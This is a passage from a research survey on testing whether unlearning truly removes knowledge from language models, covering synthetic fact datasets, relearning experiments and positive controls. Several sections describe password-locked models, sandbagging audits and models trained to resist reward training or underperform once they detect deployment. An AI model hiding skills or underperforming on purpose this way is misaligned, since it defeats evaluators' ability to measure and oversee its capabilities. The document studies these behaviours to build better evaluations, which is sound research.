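where $F$ is the ROUGE score on the forgotten contract and $R$ the score on the others. Zero would mean that the model forgot the whole contract and nothing else. With gradient difference on Llama-2-7B, the score was 65.6 for the well-connected contract and 29.4 for the other.

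Qiu and colleagues describe the well-connected contract as consistently harder to unlearn, and it was harder in 14 of 15 combinations of model and method, though with NPO the gap was five points or less. Because they had compared only two contracts, they built a second dataset with three networks of ten companies each, with 9, 21 and 45 contracts, and reported that unlearning was harder in denser networks. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) also found the well-connected contract harder to unlearn, but used the same pair of contracts. A company with more contracts also appears more often in the training text, so frequency may explain some of the difference.

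### What each world can show

PISTOL's contracts share names, but their terms are random, so a model can't deduce one contract's terms from another's. Testing whether a model can deduce a removed fact requires a world with rules, such as those of family relations, where two other facts can establish who a person's grandmother is.

| World | Usual way of teaching it | What it can show | What it cannot show |
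|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic biographies | Pretraining from scratch | Whether particular facts return; how frequency, wording and model size matter | How facts behave in a model that knows much else |
| TOFU's fictitious authors | Fine-tuning | How a restricted model differs from a cheap never-taught one | How hard pretrained knowledge is to remove; effects of links between people |
| PISTOL's contracts | Fine-tuning | Whether shared names make unlearning harder | Deduction; behavior on natural text |
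| Family relations | Fine-tuning | Whether the model can deduce a removed fact from others | The effect of removing an isolated fact |
| Children's stories sorted by language or topic | Pretraining from scratch | Whether filtering or confinement works, even with some wrong labels | Whether a particular removed fact returns |
| Arithmetic, or Korean alongside English | Pretraining from scratch | How fast a removed skill returns | Held-out recovery of separate facts |
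| Two-layer networks and models of word pairs | Training from scratch | Why relearning happens, sometimes with a mathematical derivation | Whether the same mechanism dominates in a language model |

A synthetic world of facts suits a claim about private records or specific dangerous details, because the experimenter can reveal some facts during fine-tuning and test the model on others. A synthetic skill is closer to the real target when the claim is about a capability such as troubleshooting laboratory work. But skills overlap. Someone who can add can multiply small numbers by repeated addition, so an experimenter who removes multiplication but keeps addition has to measure how well a model never taught multiplication can multiply using addition alone.

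The overlap also makes labels less precise. A program that writes a sentence about one person's employer can label the fact it teaches without error, but the label on a children's story gives only its topic, not everything a model learns from it. With exact labels, an experimenter can corrupt a known share of them and measure how much target knowledge the model still learns. This helps test methods that depend on labeling documents before pretraining.

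### How often and in how many wordings a fact appears

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) tested whether a model unlearns common facts less thoroughly than rare ones. They used Allen-Zhu and Li's method to generate 10,000 biographies, with 60,000 questions and answers about them. They split the people into four groups and made the biographies of one group, about a sixth of the total, ten times as frequent as the others. They then trained four GPT-2 models from scratch, with 20, 50, 124 and 210 million weights, on all the biographies and on the questions about half of the people. By the end of training, the models scored about 80% on questions about the other half, whether their biographies were frequent or rare.

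Krishnan and colleagues next had each model unlearn one attribute, such as the employer, for either the frequent group or an equally large rare group. The unlearning used only questions and answers, but they tested the result both with questions and by giving the model the start of a biography to complete. In the 20-million-weight model, gradient ascent cut the score on questions below 20% for both groups. But on biographies, the model that had unlearned the frequent people scored about 20 points higher than the one that had unlearned the rare people, a difference that testing with questions alone would have missed.

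The frequent group stayed harder to unlearn at every model size. The gap between the two tests was also wider in larger models, which lost the answers to questions but kept more of their ability to complete biographies. When Krishnan and colleagues trained the models to answer "I don't know" instead, biography completion never fell below 98% for either group. They suggest that the models simply memorized the new reply, which had not appeared in pretraining.

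Unlearning also lowered the model's scores on people outside the forget set. In the 20-million-weight model, scores on questions about an untouched group fell by 25%, but scores on completing the same group's biographies fell by only 10%. Gradient ascent had therefore also damaged the model's general ability to answer questions.

To check the result on real knowledge, Krishnan and colleagues used OLMo-7B, a model with publicly searchable pretraining data. They counted how often a country and its capital appeared close together in that data. The median was about 4,900 for the rare pairs and 1.7 million for the frequent ones. The model again lost the rare pairs more easily. Even where it stopped naming a well-known capital, it still scored above 99% when judging the same answer true or false.

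We can't tell from the synthetic experiment whether frequency alone was responsible. To make a biography ten times as frequent, Krishnan and colleagues picked new sentence templates for each copy, so the more frequent biographies also appeared in more wordings. Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that this variety would change how the model stores the facts.

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, kept the facts fixed and varied the text used to teach them. They extended two existing datasets. TOFU+ rewords the questions and answers in TOFU, and Eval-DU+ does the same for 862 facts about the families and lives of 100 invented people. They fine-tuned language models on different versions of the text and applied the same unlearning methods to each model.

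To compare the results, they increased the strength of unlearning step by step and recorded the model's scores on the forget set and the retain set, each as a share of its starting value. They plotted one against the other and measured the area under the curve. An area near 1 means the model loses the target facts while keeping the rest. An area of 0.5 means it loses both at the same rate, so the method isn't selective. The table gives their results for gradient ascent with one wording of each target fact.

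| How the training text presented the facts | Llama-2-7B, Eval-DU+ | Gemma-2-2B, Eval-DU+ | Llama-2-7B, TOFU+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wording for every fact | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Three wordings for the forget set only | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Three wordings for the retain set only | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Three wordings for every fact | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Paragraphs mixing facts to forget with facts to keep | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
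| Paragraphs to forget as a whole | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Mixed paragraphs with each fact in its own sentence | 0.61 | 0.57 | – |

Extra wordings for the forget set made unlearning less selective, while extra wordings for the retain set usually helped. Using three wordings for everything gave slightly better results than using one. Many of these differences were only a few hundredths. Mixed paragraphs had a clearer effect on Eval-DU+, where gradient ascent became completely unselective. Putting each of the same facts in its own sentence restored most of the selectivity.

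An evaluator who saw only the score of 0.50 might conclude that gradient ascent doesn't work, and one who saw only 0.63 might conclude that it partly works. A test for a real request, such as deleting someone's home address but not their career, should therefore include paragraphs that mention both the address and the career.

Wu and colleagues also trained for the same number of passes whether a fact had one wording or three, so a fact with three wordings appeared three times as often. Like Krishnan and colleagues, they therefore varied frequency and wording together. In a synthetic world, it is easy to vary each separately. The experimenter can describe each person in one group 100 times in a single wording, each person in a second group 100 times in 100 wordings, and each person in a third group ten times in ten wordings. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) already had the necessary material,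 with one dataset that repeats the same biography 1,000 times and another that rewords it each time.

Many wordings are also needed to show that the original model learned facts and not strings of text. On Eval-DU+, Llama-2-7B trained on one wording of each fact gave the correct word an average probability of 0.95 in the sentences it had trained on, but 0.47 in reworded ones. Training on three wordings raised the second figure to 0.68. On TOFU+, the probability fell from 0.99 to 0.12 when the wording changed, and training on three wordings raised the lower figure only to 0.16. Part of this larger drop comes from TOFU's long answers, because a model that knows a fact may still not predict the wording of a particular sentence.

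TOFU's repetitive questions can distort relearning tests too. Many ask for the full name of an author born in a given place on a given date. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that training on questions of this form about other authors brought back forgotten names more readily than training on different questions about the forgotten authors. Rewording the forget set before unlearning reduced the recovery. TOFU results may therefore depend partly on the benchmark's sentence patterns. An experimenter can check this by asking for the same facts in several unrelated forms.

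### Is fine-tuned knowledge easier to remove?

TOFU, PISTOL and most of their successors add their facts to an already trained model by fine-tuning. Dangerous knowledge in a real model usually comes from pretraining, where it may have appeared in thousands of documents and become connected with much else the model learned. If fine-tuned facts are easier to remove, removing facts about invented authors may be weak evidence that a method can remove real knowledge of biology.

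Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, compared the two directly in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, models that answer questions about images. They paired real people's faces with invented identities, and real landmarks with fictitious ones. They taught the models the invented ones by fine-tuning; the models already knew the real ones. They then applied NPO with identical settings to each group and tracked how well the models still answered questions about the pictures.

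In both models, performance on the invented material collapsed within the first pass through the forget set, while performance on the real material declined much more slowly. Averaged over eight unlearning methods, the difference was in the same direction but smaller, partly because some methods caused almost no forgetting and others severely damaged the model.

They also offer a mathematical argument. For fine-tuned knowledge, the developer can restore the weights from before fine-tuning, which removes the new facts without harming anything the model knew earlier. For pretrained knowledge, suppose that the model's score on the target has to fall by $\gamma$, and that the score can change by at most $K$ for each unit of distance the weights move. The weights must then move by at least $\gamma/K$. Suppose also that moving them a distance $d$ lowers the score on other knowledge by at least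 $\tfrac{\mu}{2}d^2-\varepsilon_0 d$, where $\mu$ measures how sharply that knowledge declines and $\varepsilon_0$ allows for a slight initial improvement. If $\varepsilon_0$ is small enough, the loss of other knowledge is at least

$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2}-\frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}>0.$$

Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption is strong. They assume that every sufficiently large change to the weights damages other knowledge, which is close to what they set out to prove. The argument about fine-tuned knowledge is also less favorable to unlearning than it appears, because restoring the earlier weights erases everything the model learned during fine-tuning, including facts about the authors that a TOFU model is supposed to keep. A developer who wants to remove only some fine-tuned facts still needs a selective method.

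The experimental result has stronger support than the proof, but the real and invented facts differed in more than the stage of training at which the model learned them. Real faces and landmarks probably appeared far more often in the training data, in more varied pictures and alongside more related facts. Krishnan and colleagues found that frequent facts are harder to unlearn even when all the facts come from pretraining, so frequency could explain part of the gap. Chew and colleagues also used LoRA both to teach the invented facts and for all the unlearning, and they note that training all the weights might give different results. In the same paper, two unlearning methods swap ranks when the learning rate rises from 0.00001 to 0.00005, so the choice of settings could matter too.

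More importantly for a test of lasting removal, the experiment did not measure how quickly the answers returned after further training. It measured only how quickly they disappeared, so it shows that fine-tuned knowledge is easier to suppress, but not whether it is easier to remove from the weights.

Their tests on real material reveal a gap that would go unnoticed in a world with only one kind of question. After RMU, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 2.5% of multiple-choice questions about pictures of the target people and objects, down from 88.8%. When the questions gave the name in words instead of a picture, it still answered 83.9% correctly, compared with 86.3% before. The model had lost the connection between the picture and the name but kept its knowledge about the person or object. An experimenter can build a similar check into a text-only world by giving each person both a name and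 an identification number.

Other work indirectly supports the concern about fine-tuning. *PULSE* (2025) argued that unlearning tests should report fine-tuned and pretrained knowledge separately, because removing them may pose different difficulties. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two studies in which behaviors learned in pretraining were harder to remove through later training than behaviors learned in fine-tuning. Those studies tested behaviors rather than individual facts, so they don't settle whether the same is true of an invented biography.

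Timing can also vary within fine-tuning. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) trained models on the same four datasets in different orders, placing the data to be unlearned first, second, third or fourth, and then applied the same unlearning to every model. The same approach could compare facts learned in pretraining with facts learned in fine-tuning, if the invented facts, their wordings and the number of times the model saw them stayed the same.

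### When each way of teaching is defensible

Maini and colleagues call their use of fine-tuning a limitation "by design", which they accepted to gain control over the facts and a never-taught model that takes little compute to train. Wu and colleagues needed 6 to 12 hours on two graphics cards for each fine-tuning run, and another 4 to 8 hours for each round of unlearning and evaluation. These runs are short enough that an experimenter can train several original and never-taught models with different random seeds and measure how much the results vary.

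Teaching the same invented facts during ordinary pretraining costs much more and has proved surprisingly difficult. A model may not retain a fact mentioned only a few times among trillions of tokens, but a fact repeated hundreds of times no longer resembles the obscure private fact it was meant to imitate. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their small model for 540 passes through its biographies. If each biography contains about 75 tokens, that is roughly 4 billion tokens for 100,000 people. A large developer could add that much text, but would also have to pay for a second full run without it to get the never-taught model.

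Training a small model only on biographies is affordable, but it leaves out much of what might make real pretrained knowledge hard to remove. Such a model has no history or science for the biographies to become entangled with. A closer imitation would mix the biographies into ordinary text throughout pretraining, vary their wording, and include facts about the same people and places that the model should keep after the removal. The never-taught model should start from the same random weights and be trained on the same ordinary text in the same order. It should also be trained on as many biographies of other invented people in place of the target ones, so that both models have equally long training and equal practice with the biography format.

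Fine-tuning is the natural choice when the real concern is about fine-tuning, for instance when a company has fine-tuned a model on customer records and must later delete some of them. It is also a reasonable way to show that an unlearning method fails. If a method can't remove invented facts that the model learned in a few passes, there is little reason to expect it to remove knowledge learned from years of web text. Success on TOFU is weaker evidence that a method works, because it could come from the features that made TOFU's facts easy to suppress.

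A claim that removal works therefore needs at least one test on facts the model learned in pretraining. Any study of data filtering or gradient masking needs one too, because these methods act while the model is first learning the material. When a second pretraining run isn't feasible, researchers can partly check a claim by applying the same unlearning method to invented facts and to real ones. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) did this with PISTOL's invented contracts and 217 questions about real authors and world facts. There is no comparison model that was never taught the real facts, but testing on them can show whether a method that looked selective on fine-tuned contracts also works on knowledge the model already had.

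## Checking the test on models known to hide a skill

If fine-tuning doesn't restore a restricted model's knowledge, the knowledge may be gone, or the fine-tuning may have been too weak to recover it. To tell which, an experimenter can run the same test on a positive control, a model that is known to have the skill but doesn't show it.

Suppose a test revives 60% of the hidden facts in a positive control and 3% in a restricted model, after subtracting the never-taught model's gain from both. If the restricted model's facts are as easy to revive as the control's, about 5% of them remain. If the test had revived only 6% of the control's facts, the same 3% would mean that half of the restricted model's facts remain.

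To build a control, the experimenter needs some way of hiding a skill and independent proof that it is still there.

### A thin layer over an intact skill

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built small models whose skills they knew exactly in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They made some with Tracr, a tool that translates a short algorithm directly into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. This meant they didn't have to infer from the outputs that the algorithm was there. They trained other models from scratch on strings generated by a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that builds strings step by step, choosing among the options at random.

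In the main task, the model counts how often a letter occurs in a string. Jain and colleagues took models that could count a's and fine-tuned them to count b's. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so a model could answer correctly by counting the a's and adding one.

Models with little pretraining on counting b's took this shortcut. They gave wrong answers when asked for the number of a's, but still computed that number internally. A simple classifier could recover it from their activations, and deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the original skill. Jain and colleagues use the term "wrapper" for the thin layer that fine-tuning had added.

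They also retrained the models to count a's. Models with plenty of earlier practice on b's began to do well again within 100 to 1,000 steps, and those with little practice took about 3,000. The comparison model, which had learned to count only b's, needed 4,500 steps and reached perfect accuracy only at the higher of two learning rates. So in the hardest case, the hidden skill reduced the training needed by only about a third.

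Jain and colleagues found the wrapper after gentle fine-tuning, with learning rates a tenth and a hundredth of the pretraining rate. At the higher rate, the classifier became less accurate on models with little prior training in counting b's, which suggests that fine-tuning had done more than add a thin wrapper.

They repeated the experiment on small models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, using three variants of the training data, and then trained them to write twists again. The table gives the percentage of stories with a twist for models fine-tuned at the higher learning rate.

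| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 44 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| Filtering and randomization | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Filtering and "mix and match" | 31 | 88 | 50 | 75 |
| Never taught twists | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

Only the model trained with randomization is a proper positive control, because the other two were still writing many twists. This model started level with the never-taught model and pulled ahead within 30 steps, but the never-taught model had overtaken it by 3,000 steps. A test that measured only the end of training would have missed the hidden skill. The percentages are nearly all multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from about 16 stories. If so, after 30 steps the model trained with randomization had written nine stories with twists and the never-taught model five.

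### Hiding a skill behind a password

Full-size language models need another way to prove that the skill is there. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Their training set was

$$D=\{(x,\,y_{\text{weak}})\}\ \cup\ \{(\text{password}+x+\text{password},\ y_{\text{strong}})\},$$

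where $x$ is a problem, $y_{\text{weak}}$ a much weaker model's answer and $y_{\text{strong}}$ a good one. For programming, they trained a Deepseek model with 7 billion weights to imitate Pythia-1B, a far less able model, whenever the password was missing. The experimenter can add the password at any time to measure how much skill is hidden, and then check how much of it a test recovers without the password.

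On programming and mathematics problems, fine-tuning for many passes on a single correct solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, recovery took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a full written solution gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorize. An evaluator who fine-tuned on ten multiple-choice questions could therefore have concluded that a model lacked the knowledge when it was hiding nearly all of it.

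The quality of the example answers mattered too. When the answers came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below its own performance with the password, however many examples it saw. Training the model again on the answers it had imitated while being locked also raised its score slightly on two of the four tasks. Some recovery can therefore happen because further training disturbs the model, not because the answers are correct.

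Greenblatt and colleagues also tested whether recovery carried over to problems unlike the examples. They fine-tuned on 512 examples from one area and tested the model on all the locked areas. In mathematics, examples from a single topic or difficulty level worked as well as examples from the whole range. On MMLU, the result depended on the subject. Recovery also carried over between programming and mathematics in a model locked on both, and usually between areas locked with different passwords, although those locks were weaker to begin with. Examples from outside the locked areas did not work very well, so a test should fine-tune on part of the removed material rather than on related material.

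*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tried the method on models with 70 billion weights. One team prepared five models, two of which were password-locked, and another team tried to identify those hiding skills. The second team used prompts, transcripts and classifiers trained on the activations, but judged only one of the five models correctly. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of a task restored full performance in both locked models, though the researchers ran this test on one of them only after the game.

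That model hid its skill only on computer security puzzles, and training it on other tasks had almost no effect on its puzzle performance. The other model underperformed on many tasks, and a demonstration from one task usually improved its performance on the others. Positive controls should include a narrowly locked model, because a test that relies on recovery spreading from one task to others may detect only locks that cover many tasks.

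Models without a hidden skill also improved. One gained 10 percentage points on graduate-level science questions. On tic-tac-toe, most models approached 100% because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration. The narrowly locked model gained about 35 points on the security puzzles from one demonstration, but only 13 from its password. Either the password didn't unlock everything or the demonstration taught the model something new. Training a never-taught model the same way would help distinguish these explanations.

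### Rewarding answers instead of supplying them

A test can also train the model without showing it any answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. One version that Greenblatt and colleagues used is called expert iteration. They had the locked model attempt 640 problems, then fine-tuned it on the best 64 attempts, and repeated this 50 times.

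Reward training recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in explaining errors in code, as long as the locked model imitated a weak model that was right often enough. It worked less well in mathematics, where the weak model, Pythia-1B, was so poor that the locked model rarely found a good solution. A model locked to produce random tokens never recovered, because all its attempts failed and the training had no success to reinforce.

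Reward training, like asking a question in many wordings, gives a model repeated chances to guess right, so even a model that was never taught a guessable fact can learn it from reward alone. It has almost no chance of learning a random six-letter name this way, because there are about 309 million possibilities. If a model in a synthetic world recovered such names through reward training, that would therefore be strong evidence that its weights still held them. Failure to recover them is much weaker evidence that they are gone, because a model that never produces the right answer is never rewarded for it.

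This approach has one reported use on the fictional contracts in the PISTOL dataset. *LUNAR* (2025) introduced an unlearning method that redirects a model's activations on examples it should forget, so that the model says it doesn't know. The paper tested the method on PISTOL and reported that it withstood attacks by someone with access to the weights. According to a forum report from July 2026, reward training brought back much of the forgotten contract information in a model unlearned this way. The training rewarded attempts that came close enough to the answers, but never showed the model the answers themselves. The unlearned model already gave some right answers when asked the same question repeatedly, so the training had correct attempts to reward.

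This is a single report on one model and one small synthetic dataset. It gives no results for a model that was never taught the material but got the same reward training, or for contract questions left out of that training. The random names make lucky guesses unlikely, but rewarding partial matches makes it easier for the model to learn an answer piece by piece. The result is a good reason to include reward training in a test, but only weak evidence of how much knowledge the unlearning method usually leaves behind.

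Later work on deliberately hidden skills has found reward training unreliable by itself. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models to resist reward training. It failed to recover their hidden skills, while fine-tuning on example answers recovered them quickly. In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) studied the case where only a weaker model can grade the answers. With reward training alone, the stronger model almost always learned to exploit the grader's mistakes instead of solving the problems. Fine-tuning it on the weaker model's answers before reward training reliably recovered the skill. Both steps failed if the model could distinguish training from later use, because it could then do well in training and underperform afterwards. A control model that does this would show whether a test depends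 on asking its questions in the same format as the training data.

### Why passing the control is not enough

Each of these controls contains a skill that someone deliberately hid to see whether a test could find it. A test that misses the skill is too weak, but finding it shows only that the test can detect a skill hidden in that particular way. An unlearning method may hide knowledge more deeply.

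Greenblatt and colleagues measured part of this difference in a toy task where small models apply simple functions to strings of digits. They locked some models by fine-tuning them after ordinary training, and trained others from scratch on the password data. The models trained from scratch needed two to four times as many examples to be unlocked to the same extent. Among the models locked by fine-tuning, those locked with more data were harder to unlock. All the models eventually recovered, but a test with just enough fine-tuning to unlock the easier ones would have underestimated what the harder ones could do.

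The password may make the skill easier to recover. While the model is being locked, it keeps using the skill whenever the password is present, but it gets no such practice during unlearning. Taylor and colleagues similarly warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons.

Brief fine-tuning on one subject also leaves traces that a test could mistake for the skill. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for experiments. It compared the models' activations on the first few tokens of unrelated web text with their activations before fine-tuning, and the differences often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. A test based on activations could therefore pass its positive control by detecting only the recent fine-tuning. Mixing ordinary pretraining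 text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the traces, though sometimes the model learned the intended behavior less well.

A test can also pass for a reason unrelated to hidden skills. In *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning*, the researchers instructed a model to fail olympiad mathematics problems. Training it on programming solutions restored much of its performance when the instruction was present during training, but not when the instruction appeared only in the test. With the instruction only in the test, training the model to ignore requests to fail programming problems worked, but so did training it to ignore requests for pirate-style comments in its code. Both kinds of training had made the model worse at following standing instructions in general. The researchers would have preferred to use models trained to hide the skill, but they had trouble making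 any that still hid it after being trained just to talk like a pirate.

For a study of lasting removal, the control should therefore have the skill hidden in its weights, preferably from early in training. If the experimenter locks the skill by fine-tuning, they can use more data, mix in ordinary text and update all the weights. The never-taught model should go through the same procedure, so that the locking cannot explain a difference between the two. Another useful control is a model like Lee and colleagues' student, which needs no password. It was trained to match a never-taught model's outputs but still relearned the missing skill quickly.

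If the restricted model includes a defense against fine-tuning, the control needs that defense too. An attack could unlock an ordinary password-locked model and still fail on one defended with TAR, which makes the first steps of fine-tuning unstable. An experimenter could detect this problem by adding TAR's defense to a model with a known hidden skill and adjusting the attack until it recovers the skill.

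The controls should also vary in how much knowledge they hide. Most of them hide an entire skill, but a restricted model may retain only a few facts. In a synthetic world, the experimenter can teach separate models 5%, 10% and 20% of the target facts, hide those facts in the same way and run the full test on each model. If the test detects the hidden knowledge in the 20% model but can't distinguish the 10% model from one that was never taught the facts, a negative result doesn't rule out that a tenth of the facts remain.

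## Fine-tuning on part of the removed material and testing the rest

Once a positive control has shown that fine-tuning can revive hidden knowledge, the experimenter can try it on a restricted model. The held-out design has four steps:

1. The experimenter chooses facts that the original model knows and that give no clue to one another.
2. The developer removes all of them.
3. The experimenter splits the facts at random and fine-tunes the restricted model on one part, with the correct answers.
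4. The experimenter asks about the other part, then puts a never-taught model through the same fine-tuning and the same questions.

Suppose the facts are the birthdays of 1,000 invented people, and the fine-tuning covers 800 of them. Those 800 birthdays contain no information about the other 200. If the restricted model's score on the 200 rises from 25% to 70%, while the never-taught model stays near 25%, the restricted model's weights must have contained those birthdays before the fine-tuning, which only undid whatever kept the model from giving them.

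This reasoning fails if a model can infer one fact from another. For example, the WMDP test of hazardous knowledge has two differently worded questions about what "grunts" are in the hacking tool Covenant. If one is used for fine-tuning and the other is held out, a model with no prior knowledge of Covenant could still answer the held-out question correctly.

### What Deeb and Roger found

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built the design around a strict definition of removal. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $\theta$ the original model's weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete if

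$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning would be no different, apart from the usual randomness of training. Accuracy on the held-out facts serves as a practical estimate, because high accuracy is possible only if the weights still depend on the answers.

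They argue that independent facts allow a stronger test. In an ordinary relearning test, the attack is weak because the evaluator has to use only a few examples to avoid teaching the model what it is supposed to have forgotten. If the facts are independent, the evaluator can fine-tune on hundreds of them without revealing the rest to the model.

| Dataset | Contents | How Deeb and Roger kept the facts separate |
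|---|---|---|
| Years | Events of the 20th century and their dates | Chose distinct events |
| MMLU | General-knowledge questions | Put whole groups of subjects on one side of the split |
| WMDP-Deduped | Questions on biology and computer security | Dropped skill questions and near-duplicates, leaving 785 of 3,260 |
| Random Birthdays | Invented names and birth years | Generated both at random, then taught them by fine-tuning |

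The study tested gradient difference, RMU and random incorrect answer, which trains the model on sentences that state the wrong options as facts, mainly on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. The strength of each method was set so that accuracy on other knowledge fell by no more than 5%. The unlearning used plain sentences, while the fine-tuning and the test used four-choice questions. Each fine-tuning run covered 628 facts and left 157 for the test. The study tried six learning rates and two choices of which 157 facts to hold out.

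The recovery rate is the unlearned model's held-out accuracy after fine-tuning divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. On the three datasets of knowledge from pretraining, it was at least 88% for every method. Stronger unlearning did little to prevent recovery. On the Years dataset, fine-tuning brought back most of the dates even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other knowledge to 25%.

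The recovery rate doesn't correct for guessing, so it somewhat overstates recovery. If a model originally scored 68% and returns to 60%, its recovery rate is 88%, but it has regained 81% of the gap between guessing and its original score. A model that only guessed would have a recovery rate of 37%.

The correction matters more for Random Birthdays, where the gradient difference and random incorrect answer methods had recovery rates below 35%. Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned a model that had never learned the birthdays, and its held-out accuracy reached at most 31.2%. If the original model scored close to 100%, a recovery rate below 35% is about what complete removal would produce. RMU's recovery rate was still high.

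An earlier version of the paper reported recovery on this dataset too. The name generator had produced a few duplicates, so some names appeared with different birthdays. A conference reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery after the other two methods disappeared. Roger's accompanying post, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, still states that no method came close to halving held-out accuracy on any of the four datasets, which is no longer true of the birthdays dataset.

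Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse, and advise against relying on fine-tuned facts alone. A positive control is evidence against another possible explanation, that their test was too weak to recover the birthdays. They taught a model birthdays by updating only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by updating only the second half, so the first half still held everything it had learned. The model also had to keep the birthdays of other invented people, so it couldn't just stop answering questions about birthdays. Its accuracy on the forget set was 35% after unlearning, and fine-tuning on part of that set quickly raised it to 83%.

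A reader of the post objected that the test might be too strict. Removing everything about Harry Potter could leave a distinctive gap in the model's knowledge, so that a little related text would let the model recover the rest. Roger answered that an attacker could exploit such a gap too. The objection hardly applies to random facts, because a gap that lets a model recover a particular birth year must contain information about that year.

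### Why relearning one half can restore the other

*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect in two models small enough to inspect. The first model decides whether a point in a square belongs to a small cluster or to the background points scattered over the whole square. It covers the square with a 12-by-12 grid of overlapping bumps, each with an adjustable weight, and classifies a point by adding up the weighted bumps there. The model had to forget two groups of clusters, A and B, and keep a third. After unlearning, it recognized 2% of A, but retraining it on B alone raised this to 93%.

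The second model predicts the next letter in strings made of a, b and r. Both a and b are nearly always followed by r, while r is followed by a or b with equal probability. After unlearning, the model assigned equal probability to all three letters after a or b. Retraining it on what follows b raised its accuracy on what follows a from 33% to 76%, compared with 91% originally. Qian and colleagues report that this recovered 73% of the lost accuracy.

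A simpler invented model shows how this happens. Suppose the score for A is $u+a$ and the score for B is $u+b$, where $u$ is a weight they share, like a bump that covers points from both groups. A positive score means that the model recognizes the group. Both scores start at +3, and unlearning must lower both to −3. Gradient descent lowers $u$ by 4 but $a$ and $b$ by only 2 each, because $u$ contributes to both scores. Retraining B back to +3 then raises $u$ by 3 and $b$ by 3. The score for A rises from −3 to 0, even though the retraining used no examples of A.

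Qian and colleagues call the shared change an inhibitor. Their remedy, layered unlearning, is to force the model to build several. They split the forget set into groups $F_1,\dots,F_k$ and unlearn in $k$ stages. At stage $i$, the model must forget the first $i$ groups while keeping the remaining groups and the ordinary retain set $R$:

$$\theta_i=U\big(\theta_{i-1};\ \text{forget } F_1\cup\dots\cup F_i;\ \text{keep } R\cup F_{i+1}\cup\dots\cup F_k\big).$$

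In the invented model, the first stage has to lower A while leaving B at +3, so it mostly changes A's own weight. The second stage lowers B, and the resulting change to the shared weight lowers A further.

| Scores in the invented model | Both forgotten at once | A forgotten first, then both |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A +3, B +3 | A +3, B +3 |
| After the first stage | – | A −3, B +3 |
| After unlearning | A −3, B −3 | A −6, B −3 |
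| After retraining B only | A 0, B +3 | A −3, B +3 |
| After retraining A only | A +3, B 0 | A +3, B +1.5 |

After layered unlearning, retraining on B no longer brings back A, but retraining on A still brings back B. This was also true in the plane model, where retraining on B restored recognition of A to only 30%, while retraining on A restored recognition of B to 96%. In the letter model, the protection worked in both directions, and recovery reached just over 50% instead of nearly 80%.

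Neither toy model meets Deeb and Roger's requirement that the facts be independent. In the letter model, a and b have the same usual successor, so learning one gives a strong hint about the other. In the plane, the bumps overlap, so what the model learns about B carries over to nearby points in A. Recovery was weaker when Qian and colleagues kept the groups in separate regions. A model that had never learned either group might also have improved on A after training on B. The toy models show how a single change can hide two things and how retraining can undo it for both, but they don't show that the weights still held A.

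Something similar can happen without deliberate unlearning. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) trained a model on synthetic biographies and then on new tasks. Its performance on the first task collapsed, but training on half of that task's data restored that performance. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) found partial recovery even when the old biographies never reappeared.

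### Layered unlearning in a language model

Qian and colleagues tried the method on Zephyr, a language model with 7 billion weights, using RMU and a simplified form of NPO. They split each dataset into three groups and fine-tuned on every combination of one or two groups. They also compared two kinds of fine-tuning data, multiple-choice questions and plain text on the same material. The table gives some of the RMU models' accuracy on the held-out group. Guessing would give 25%.

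| Dataset | Fine-tuned on | Tested on | RMU: questions / text | Layered RMU: questions / text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Third group | First group | 43 / 50 | 26 / 36 |
| WMDP | First group | Third group | 45 / 49 | 50 / 54 |
| Years | Third group | First group | 54 / 58 | 29 / 32 |
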